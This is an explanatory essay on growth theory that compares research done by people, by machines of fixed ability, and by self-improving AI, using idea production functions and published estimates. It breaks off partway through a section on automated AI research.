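# Economic growth when research is automated: human-only, robot-only and self-improving regimes compared

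## How do growth models describe research done only by people?

In growth theory, economists try to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Adding more machines of the same design cannot sustain that growth, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Economists therefore attribute long-run growth mainly to technological progress, meaning better designs, methods and recipes, which they call "ideas". Since the 1990s, many have described this progress with an equation in which the rate of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the ideas already known.

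Economists wrote the equation with human researchers in mind. Several now use it to ask what would happen if machines did the research, and their answers range from a modest speed-up to runaway growth. The human case is the natural baseline for those answers and the only one with a long record of data.

### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Paul Romer received a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work based on the idea that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) gives an example in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Raising the productivity of a million workers by giving each of them a computer takes a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program needs to be invented only once for all of them to use it at the same time.

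A firm that builds a second, identical factory on identical land, with the same machines and the same number of workers, should double its output without having to invent the product again. If its ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

In the simplest model, output equals the stock of ideas, A, times the number of production workers. (Jones raises A to a power that measures how much ideas matter to production, which is set to one here for simplicity.) Output per person then depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Capital is different, because spreading a fixed number of machines over more workers leaves fewer machines for each worker. A larger population can produce more ideas, and everyone in it can use all of them.

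The relevant population is the world's, or at least the part of it in technological contact, so the equation does not predict that countries with more people grow faster. As Jones points out, Luxembourg and Singapore do not rely only on inventions made within their borders.

### The idea production function

The equation for new ideas, in the form that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it, is:

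dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. In research on AI itself, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computing power achieves.
- dA/dt is the rate of new ideas: how much A rises per unit of time.
- L is research effort. Here it is simply the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the productivity of each researcher, and its value depends on the units.
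- λ is the crowding parameter. Twice as many researchers working at once will often duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating, so that they produce less than twice as much. A λ below 1 captures this.
- β is the fishing-out parameter. It measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises, on the analogy of a pond from which anglers have already taken the easy fish.

What people usually mean by growth is a percentage rate. Dividing both sides by A gives it:

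growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The two versions are consistent. When β is between 0 and 1, a higher A makes dA/dt larger, so past discoveries help today's researchers produce more in absolute terms. But dA/dt rises by a smaller proportion than A, so the percentage growth rate falls. "Ideas are getting harder to find" refers to this percentage rate, meaning that it takes more effort to improve technology by another 1%. Past discoveries make a fixed absolute improvement harder only when β exceeds 1.

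Both exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If λ is 0.6, 1% more researchers produce 0.6% more new ideas a year, and twice as many researchers produce about 52% more, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. The elasticity of new ideas with respect to the existing stock is 1−β.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also uses that second elasticity to classify the possible paths of A when outside factors stay constant. If a 1% higher A brings exactly 1% more new ideas, growth is exponential, meaning that the growth rate stays constant and each doubling takes as long as the last. If it brings less than 1% more, the growth rate falls as A rises, and growth is slower than exponential. If it brings more than 1% more, the growth rate keeps rising, each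 doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is super-exponential. When A affects new ideas only directly, as in the equation with a fixed L, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential, so any faster growth has to come from L.

### Three regimes

In the human-only regime, people supply all research effort. L is the number of researchers, so research effort grows only as fast as that number.

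In the robot-only regime, machines do all the research, and their research does not change their own ability or running cost. A "robot" here is any machine that does research, whether or not it has a body.

In the recursive self-improvement (RSI) regime, AI systems supply research effort, and their discoveries raise the amount or quality of that effort, so L depends on A.

These labels are for convenience, and papers define them differently. Ord uses "RSI" for everything from humans doing almost all the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues found the term used sometimes for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and sometimes only for one that has fully automated that improvement. They prefer to ask whether AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs such as people and computing power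 did not grow, a condition they call self-sustaining acceleration.

### Long-run growth with human researchers

The first models of this family, including Romer's, in effect set β to zero. The growth rate of A is then δL^λ, so a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from the industrialised countries contradict this "scale effect", because research effort there had grown a great deal over the post-war decades while productivity growth had stayed flat or declined. He kept Romer's framework but let β exceed zero, which changed what determines long-run growth.

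The derivation takes three steps. Let the number of researchers grow at a constant rate n. In the expression δ L^λ A^(−β), growth in L pushes the growth rate of A up, and growth in A pushes it down. The upward push is λn per year and the downward push is β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate can therefore hold steady only when the two are equal:

long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

An economy growing at a different rate moves towards this one over time. If A grows faster than λn/β, ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers increases, so growth slows. If A grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. The formula doesn't include δ or the share of the population in research, so a government that moves more people into research, or makes each researcher more productive, raises the level of technology permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Economists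 call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research. In the long run, each doubling of research effort yields roughly r doublings of A.

Two sets of numbers make this concrete. Take λ = 0.6 in both, with β = 0.4 in one (so r = 1.5) and β = 0.8 in the other (so r = 0.75). These are illustrations and not estimates. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, A grows 6% a year in the first case and 3% in the second. In the human-only regime it makes no qualitative difference that one value of r lies above 1 and the other below: both economies grow steadily, one twice as fast as the other. (The line at r = 1 begins to matter once AI systems' discoveries raise their own research effort.)

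Suppose the research workforce doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4%. In the r = 1.5 case, the growth rate of A jumps from 6% to about 9%, then falls back towards 6%, closing half of the gap in about 21 years. The level of technology ends up about 2.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Because such temporary effects can last for decades, it is hard to tell from the historical record whether an economy is on its long-run path or still approaching it.

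If the number of researchers stops growing, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. A still rises without limit, but by ever smaller percentages. Solving the equation with L fixed shows that A eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β, which is slower than exponential growth. The table starts both economies on their 4% paths and then freezes the number of researchers.

| | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
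|---|---|---|
| Growth of A while researchers increase 4% a year | 6% | 3% |
| Growth of A 50 years after the number of researchers freezes | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Growth of A 100 years after | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Rise in A over those 100 years | 21-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Rise in A over 100 years had researchers kept increasing | about 400-fold | 20-fold |

The growth rate halves after about 42 years in both columns. Constant effort is enough for progress, then, but not for exponential progress.

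Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) extended this result in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, adding physical capital, research spending and the obsolescence of old knowledge, and found that population still drives long-run growth. But in their model the economy does not always approach its long-run path smoothly. If existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, a stock of knowledge that overshoots its path can leave too few new ideas to replace what goes out of date. The stock then shrinks, discovery gets easier again, and the economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation. Their proof that such cycles exist covers only a special form of the equation, and they describe the parameter values in their more complex simulations as a stress test, not a fit to data.

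### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

This all depends on β being above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested that in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by splitting growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and their research productivity (growth per unit of research effort). If β were zero and λ were one, research productivity would stay constant and growth would rise in proportion to the effective number of researchers. They ran the test for the US economy as a whole and then for particular industries, products and firms.

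Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Sustaining that rate took more and more research by companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC. By the end of the period, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The growth rate stayed the same, whereas with β at zero it should have risen 18-fold too. This means that research productivity halved every ten to twelve years.

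An 18-fold rise over four or five decades means research effort grew by 6% or 7% a year. With λ set to one, the long-run formula gives β as n divided by the growth rate of A. That is 6–7% divided by 35%, which Jones puts at about 0.2. For the whole US economy, economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Its growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s while the effective number of researchers has multiplied. Again setting λ to one, Jones puts β for the whole economy at roughly 3.

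The chip estimate, β = 0.2, means r = 5, so each doubling of research effort brought five doublings of chip density. The estimate for the US economy, β = 3, means r = 1/3, so research effort must double three times for productivity to double once. Both of the illustrative values of r above lie between these two. "Ideas get harder to find" thus covers fields with very different returns to research, and an estimate for one field is little guide to another. The choice of λ = 1 does not affect these values of r, because steady trends in effort and output determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.6, β would be 0.12 for chips and 1.8 for the US economy.

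In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a short review for the OECD, Clancy examined the studies that followed these claims and found considerable agreement that constant research effort, as usually measured, does not produce a constant rate of proportional progress. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk, attributes the pattern to markets that have become worse at turning breakthrough technologies into productivity. If that is right, part of the β of 3 for the US economy reflects how badly ideas spread rather than how hard they are to discover. This objection applies much less to Moore's law, because transistors per chip is a direct technical measure that doesn't depend on markets. So there is good reason to believe that β is positive, but much less reason to treat a value as high as 3 as a property of research.

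### When ideas produced more people

A formula in which growth settles to a steady rate fits poorly with most of human history, during which growth sped up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with the same ingredients and an added link from technology to population. Through most of the past, better technology increased the population but did not make people richer for long.

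His simplest model combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. Output comes from ideas, people and a fixed amount of land, so income per person falls as population grows, and population adjusts until income returns to the level at which population is stable. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports a fixed percentage more people (3% if output has an elasticity of two-thirds with respect to labour). The second assumption is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together, these assumptions imply that population's growth rate is proportional to its size. A population twice as large grows twice as fast, so growth is much faster than exponential.

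Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back a million years. A few rows show the pattern. Each growth rate is the average from that date to the next date in his data.

| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% |
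| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Across all 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The early figures are archaeologists' guesses, but Kremer argued that random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it, and leaving out everything before 200 BC barely changed the slope. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

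The equation for this kind of growth has a singularity, a definite date at which population becomes infinite. This is a property of the equation, not a forecast that anything will actually become infinite. In 1960, three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a similar curve and extrapolated it to a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumed was a joke. The curve stopped fitting the data long before that date, which has now passed.

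Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because discoveries support a larger population, which includes more researchers. Kremer used Jones's more general equation, which in the present notation makes the growth rate of population proportional to population raised to the power λ − β(1−α), where α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. Growth accelerates as long as that power is positive, which means that r exceeds 1−α. With α at two-thirds, the threshold is one-third, and r is above it in both illustrative cases.

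Jones's estimate for the modern US economy, r = 1/3, is exactly at that threshold and would imply no acceleration. This is one more sign that the estimate may not describe discovery in general, although a weaker one if land mattered less than it does in the simple model. When Kremer added capital and tried a land share of 10%, the threshold dropped to about a tenth. When he fitted ancient and modern growth together, he got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, hence r = 2. That fit uses round numbers (technology growing 2% a year, population 1%). A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

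In a rival explanation, population plays no part and technology accelerates by itself, with a negative β. To match the historical data, β would have to be about −3, so the doubling of technology since the Second World War should have made its growth rate eight times as high. No increase close to that size occurred.

### Where more researchers come from now

Kremer also explains why the acceleration ended. Population can grow only so fast, so when technology improves too quickly for births to keep up, income per person starts to rise. Past a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth falls even as technology advances, as it has since the 1960s. Better ideas no longer produce more potential inventors, so L stops depending on A and the economy approaches Jones's steady rate of λn/β.

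In Jones's reading, the United States has grown well above its long-run rate for more than half a century. He calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950. More than 80% came from rising education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a growing share of the world's population working in research. None of these can continue forever. The share of people in research cannot pass 100%, and years of schooling cannot keep rising over a lifetime of fixed length. No human population could sustain the running example's 4% a year indefinitely either. A research workforce can grow that fast only while a rising share of people go into research.

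Jones doubts that better researchers could take the place of more researchers. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of schooling then makes researchers much better, but the next generation, after the same twenty years, is no better than the last. For quality to grow exponentially, people would have to learn in proportion to what is already known, so that a child whose parents had twice the education learned twice as much in every hour at school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for that. The number of people, by contrast, can grow exponentially because each generation's size is naturally a multiple of the size of the one before.

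That multiple can be less than one. Jones counts slowing and even negative population growth among the reasons to expect slower progress. In the equation, a shrinking workforce differs in kind from a constant one, because with fewer researchers every year facing harder problems, the remaining improvements add up to a finite total and A approaches a ceiling. If the two example economies start at 6% and 3% growth and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, then after a century A is growing by 1.2% a year in the first and 0.6% in the second. Technology never exceeds about 56 times its starting level in the first economy, or about 7.5 times in the second.

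## What changes if machines of fixed ability do all the research?

Suppose machines replaced all human researchers, and each did research exactly as well as the average one, at a cost that never fell. The idea production function would keep its form, with L counting robots instead of people, and ideas would still get harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that, in the fishing analogy, AI may fix a problem with the anglers but leaves the pond as it was. They allow that some of the difficulty may come from how much a human mind has to learn before it can add anything, in which case a machine that absorbs more of what is already known might face a lower β. In the cases here, however, robots have the same λ and β as people.

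Using machines can change the supply of researchers. People take decades to raise and train, and rich countries do not have more children when research goes well, whereas machines can be built in factories. The outcome therefore depends on what determines the number of machines. There are four cases: the number is fixed, it grows at an externally set rate, society buys machines with what human workers produce, or machines produce everything, including more machines.

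In the last two cases, discoveries make the economy richer, which leads to more researchers. A broad definition of recursive self-improvement would include that. Here the cases count as robot-only because each robot stays exactly as good at research as the first one.

### A fixed number of robots

With L constant, growth slows just as it does with a constant human workforce. If growth starts at 6% (r = 1.5), it falls to 2.7% after 50 years.

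Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That figure, which rests on a very uncertain estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, is roughly the number of human researchers today. Replacing 10 million people with as many equivalent machines would change nothing in the equation.

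With λ at 0.6, ten times as many robots would at first raise growth about fourfold, from 6% to 24%. Growth would then fall to 12% after ten years and to 2.3% after a century, compared with 1.8% without the extra robots. Little of the jump survives because solving the equation with L fixed shows that the growth rate after t years cannot exceed 1/(βt), whatever the size of the workforce. After a century, that limit is 2.5% with β at 0.4 and 1.25% with β at 0.8.

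Making every robot ten times as productive doesn't change the long-run growth rate either, because it multiplies δ by ten and δ does not appear in 1/(βt). The growth rate still heads towards zero, but the level of technology ends up much higher. In the r = 1.5 example, ten times as many robots eventually leave A about 32 times as high as it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, but the distinction would hardly matter to anyone living through the first decade.

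### Robots that arrive at an outside rate

If the number of robots grows at a steady rate that doesn't depend on their discoveries, the formula for human researchers still applies. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of robots.

A grows faster because robots can multiply faster than human researchers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If each robot always needs the same amount of computing power, and research gets a constant share of the total, the number of robots also grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 1.7 doublings. With r = 1.5, A then doubles 2.6 times a year, a sixfold increase. With r = 0.75, it doubles 1.3 times a year, a 2.4-fold increase. If there are initially as many robots as the human researchers they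 replace, and A starts at its old growth rate of 6% or 3% a year, its growth rate gets halfway to the new level in under five years.

No human workforce could come near this, and no machine has become any better at research. But growth rises to a new steady rate rather than accelerating indefinitely, and r again determines only how high that rate is. The calculation holds λ at 0.6 however many robots there are, an assumption that a writer for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, considers implausible.

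The outside rate also has to last. More recent figures from Epoch AI show quarterly additions to computing capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity also came to grow 2.5-fold a year, A would grow fourfold a year instead of sixfold, or twofold instead of 2.4-fold. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP, so it could rise 50-fold or a little more before it took up all of GDP. If capacity grew only through higher spending, growth of 3.3-fold a year would reach that limit in between three and four years. Cheaper chips would delay this, but eventually the number of robots depends on what the economy can afford.

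### Robots bought with what people produce

In the third case, people still make all the goods, and society spends a constant share of those goods on research robots. Output is A times N, the number of production workers, so the number of robots rises in proportion to A × N. Trammell and Korinek substitute this for L in the idea production function:

growth rate of A ∝ (A × N)^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β) × N^λ

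With N constant, growth speeds up as A rises if λ exceeds β, and slows down if λ is less than β. A doubling of A doubles output, which buys twice as many robots, and their research yields r further doublings of A. If r is 1.5, the gains get larger each round and the equation has a singularity. If r is 0.75, the gains shrink each round and growth fades. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

The substitution simplifies by assuming that the stock of robots keeps pace with output. When growth is very fast, the stock falls behind because most robots were built when output was lower. Aghion and colleagues analyzed this lag in a version with λ = 1. They found that capital grows more slowly than ideas, but the singularity still occurs as long as β is below 1, the same condition as under the simplification.

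If r is below 1, long-run growth still depends on population growth, but automating research raises the long-run growth rate of A from n × r to n × r/(1−r), where n is the population growth rate. With population growth of 1% and r = 0.75, A grows at 3% a year instead of 0.75%. With r = 1/3, the value implied by Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole US economy, it grows at 0.5% instead of 0.33%. Trammell and Korinek conclude that, on this estimate, automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population.

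Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why r might be higher for machines. As a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average ability of researchers may have fallen, which makes the returns to research seem to diminish faster than they do. Robots can all be copies of the best one, so their average ability need not fall as their number grows. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate that corrects for this and puts r at about 3/5, nearly double the usual figure but still below 1. Crowding might also be less of a problem for one large machine than for many separate brains that can only communicate slowly, which would raise λ. Nobody has data on that yet, so it is hard to say which side of the line this case would fall on.

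### Robots that build robots

Let machines make the goods as well. Output is then A × K, where K is the number of machines, and society puts a share s of it into building more of them. Trammell and Korinek point out that A now has a simple meaning: how many machines one machine can build in a year. Ignoring wear and tear:

growth rate of K = s × A

Output would grow exponentially even if technology (A) never changed, whereas a fixed human workforce could not produce exponential growth without new technology.

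Now add research, and let a constant share of the machines work on it. As in the case of an outside rate, the growth rate of A moves towards r times the growth rate of the robots. But the robots' growth rate is itself proportional to A. Better technology makes machines multiply faster, and the larger number of machines improves technology faster, so the target keeps moving up. The growth rate of A ends up at

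λ × s × A / (1+β)

It is proportional to A, as in Kremer's model of early population growth, which produces a singularity for any positive λ and β. A high β slows the growth of A at every level of technology but cannot stop it from accelerating.

Suppose the stock of machines initially grows 20% a year. Growth in A then starts at 6% a year in the r = 1.5 example, 3% in the r = 0.75 example, and 1.3% in a third example with r = 1/3 (λ = 0.6 and β = 1.8). The singularities come after about 13, 20 and 31 years, respectively. These figures illustrate the equations and depend on the assumed 20%. If people made the goods and the population were constant, growth in the second and third examples would fade instead.

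### Why making the goods matters so much

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review a dozen arguments for and against AI-driven growth of more than 30% a year, which is what they mean by "explosive". Their first argument gives a condition that covers both of the last two cases. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of everything it can produce for itself, such as machines and buildings, with A held fixed. Growth accelerates to a singularity if

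r + d > 1

When people make all the goods, more robots produce more ideas but don't directly produce more goods, so d is zero and r alone has to exceed 1. If machines make everything, duplicating the factories and their robots doubles output, so d is 1 and any positive r is enough. According to the argument from increasing returns, research adds to that doubling, so output more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner.

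| Who makes the goods | d | r must exceed | r = 1/3 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 1 | fades | fades | accelerates |
| People, with machines contributing one-third | 1/3 | 2/3 | fades | accelerates | accelerates |
| Machines, with land contributing 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | accelerates | accelerates | accelerates |
| Machines only | 1 | 0 | accelerates | accelerates | accelerates |

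The second row is close to capital's share of income today, but it is optimistic. It assumes that machines keep contributing a third however many of them there are. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that labour becomes the tighter constraint when capital piles up, which brings the threshold back towards 1. (Mixed cases like this also took some time to prove. Trammell found an error in the argument that Aghion and colleagues had published and supplied a correct one, and Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, posted a more elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

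Kremer's condition for the acceleration of early population growth, r > 1−α, is the same formula, with workers added by births instead of factories. Erdil and Besiroglu describe labour as unusual because it is a main driver of production but cannot be increased by reinvestment. Machines that can do people's work would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, which broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, so d needs to be only 0.68, which they regard as well below what studies of returns to scale find.

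In these models, whether the research workforce can reproduce itself therefore matters more than how talented it is. A fixed group of robots with ten times the talent produced faster growth for a few decades. Machines no better than an average worker make growth accelerate if they can build more of themselves, even when returns to research are poor.

It also explains why Trammell and Korinek find that automating production transforms growth more robustly than automating research alone. If machines make the goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate of output itself grows exponentially, regardless of how λ compares with β. If research has a maximum speed, for instance because some experiments must wait for others, automating research might add little on its own, but automating production would still raise growth dramatically. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated,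 Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, similarly gives about 80% odds that robots building chips and chip factories would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating, against about 50% for AI that only improves its own software.

Automated research still matters. Trammell and Korinek expect it to speed up the development of machines that can take over production, so the period in which robots do the research and people make the goods might be short.

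### Saving, construction and natural resources

The condition r + d > 1 determines whether growth accelerates, but its initial speed depends on how much of its output an economy reinvests and how much its machines cost. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) calculates growth under full automation as the investment share times the yearly output of a unit of machine capital, minus the rate at which machines wear out. It takes a benchmark of 18% a year from a model by Korinek and Suh, in which each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. Reaching 18% requires investing 56% of output. With the same machines and an investment share of 25%, growth would be 2.5%. If machines wore out faster than the economy replaced them, there would be no growth for research to speed up.

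Better technology would raise the return on investment, and people might respond by saving either more or less. Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how people trade off present and future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration once A was rising. A possible fall in saving is therefore a stronger objection to a fast start than to eventual acceleration.

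Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic about the start. They set technological progress to zero and ask how cheap a digital worker has to be for output to grow 30% a year. At 2023 hardware prices, they put the computing cost of matching a human brain at about $15,000 per worker. An economy that saved 20% of its income, about as much as rich Western countries have saved, would then grow faster than 30% a year. But the $15,000 covers only computing. They mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, and adding that to every worker would push the required saving rate above 80% in their formula. An estimate ten times as high for matching the brain would push it to 100%. If the trend they cite continued, however, falling hardware prices would cut the computing cost by a factor of ten in eight or nine years.

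Factories and power stations also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting investment adjust gradually to the amount people want to invest, and conclude that delays reduce growth only by a constant factor, though it can be large enough to matter. In their equation, an economy that would otherwise grow 30% a year grows 21% with a typical delay of two years and 16% with a delay of five, both well short of their definition of explosive growth. For comparison, they cite China's catch-up growth of around 10% a year over long periods and 15% in its best years. If technology keeps improving, growth still accelerates despite such delays. With a strict minimum building time, however, an economy could still grow very fast but could not reach a singularity.

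Natural resources must eventually limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of the habitable surface. Even if output could grow only 100-fold before it ran out of room, with no improvement in how efficiently it used land, it could grow at 30% a year for 17 years. They judge it unlikely (a probability of 10% to 33%) that land, energy or slow-growing capital would prevent explosive growth.

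Current prices support the same conclusion for now. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5%, d would be 0.95, and almost any r would be enough for growth to accelerate. But the share might rise, because land and energy could become the scarce input as machines multiplied. In that version of their model, growth keeps accelerating until the resource share exceeds r. Before growth began to slow, the share would have to rise from 5% to a third if r = 1/3, or to three-quarters if r = 0.75. If r were above 1, the share could never get that high. So if resources become scarce, the returns to research matter again even when machines do everything, but only after a long period of acceleration.

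Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth by the end of the century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. Even then, official GDP might not track that growth closely. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that we can infer little from theory alone about how full automation would affect measured growth once new kinds of goods appear.

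## What changes if the AI researchers improve themselves?

Machines that build machines enlarge the research workforce only as fast as factories can make chips and power stations can run them. AI systems can also enlarge it by discovering better software, which gets more research out of existing computers.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned that certainty.

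Good's argument does not specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long the design work would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would only approach about 21%. Good left out diminishing returns, which the idea production function represents with β.

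*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) adds diminishing returns to research, using a numerical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this example because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the number of researchers only doubles.

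Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

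### Closing the loop

The idea production function gives the same result in general form. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers, and let A be software efficiency. Effective research labour is then

L = C × A

If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

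and dividing by A gives the percentage rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now supplies twice as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next 1% improvement harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With C constant, growth accelerates if λ exceeds β (r above 1), is exponential if they are equal (r = 1), and slows down if λ is less than β (r below 1). Growth that accelerates on fixed hardware is a simple case of what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

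The exponent λ−β also appeared when people bought research robots with what they produced, but here nobody has to buy or build anything. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The relevant r also changes, from the returns to research across the whole economy to the returns to research on AI software.

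In the running example (λ = 0.6), λ−β is 0.2 when r = 1.5. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. When r = 0.75, λ−β is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. If the first doubling after full automation also took six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) would take five years at a constant pace, just under three years with r = 1.5, and about ten years with r = 0.75.

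The table compares the three regimes using the slow starting rates from the earlier examples, 6% and 3% a year, so that only the source of research effort differs between the columns.

| | People only | Machines of fixed ability | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, L | People, increasing 4% a year | A constant number of machines | Constant computing power × software efficiency |
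| r = 1.5: growth of A after 50 years (6% at the start) | 6% | 2.7% | 15% |
| r = 1.5: long run | Steady growth | Growth fades | Growth accelerates, with a singularity after 83 years |
| r = 0.75: growth of A after 50 years (3% at the start) | 3% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| r = 0.75: long run | Steady growth | Growth fades | Growth fades, but more slowly |

When r is 0.75, self-improving AI on fixed hardware does better than machines of fixed ability but worse than a human workforce that keeps growing. Self-improvement alone is not enough to make a research system's growth accelerate or even hold steady.

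In practice hardware has kept growing, and self-improvement multiplies the effect of that growth even when r is below 1. As with the purchased robots, the long-run growth rate of A rises from n × r to n × r/(1−r), where n is now the growth rate of computing power. With r at 0.75, this rate quadruples. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as in the earlier example, A would grow 36-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, for as long as the hardware kept growing and λ stayed at 0.6.

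Whether r is above or below 1 also matters less over a few years than in the long run. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold improvement takes 66 months if r = 0.95 and 55 months if r = 1.05. Growth eventually fades in the first case and reaches a singularity in the second, but an observer would have trouble telling them apart for the first five years.

Full automation could also bring a sudden jump in the number of researchers before any feedback begins. Eth and Davidson guess that this jump might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two months. In their examples, the first doubling of AI software, counting better capabilities as well as efficiency, takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes much slower.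 With r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eth and Davidson say the slower path "fizzles", but its first year still brings roughly as much progress as leading AI systems have recently made in a year from software and hardware together. These figures leave out crowding (λ is in effect 1), and they note that including it would bring both paths closer to steady exponential growth.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

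Chan and colleagues applied the equation to AI research, using Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of λ and β for three areas of AI. They averaged the estimates across the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4 and a λ−β of 0.39.

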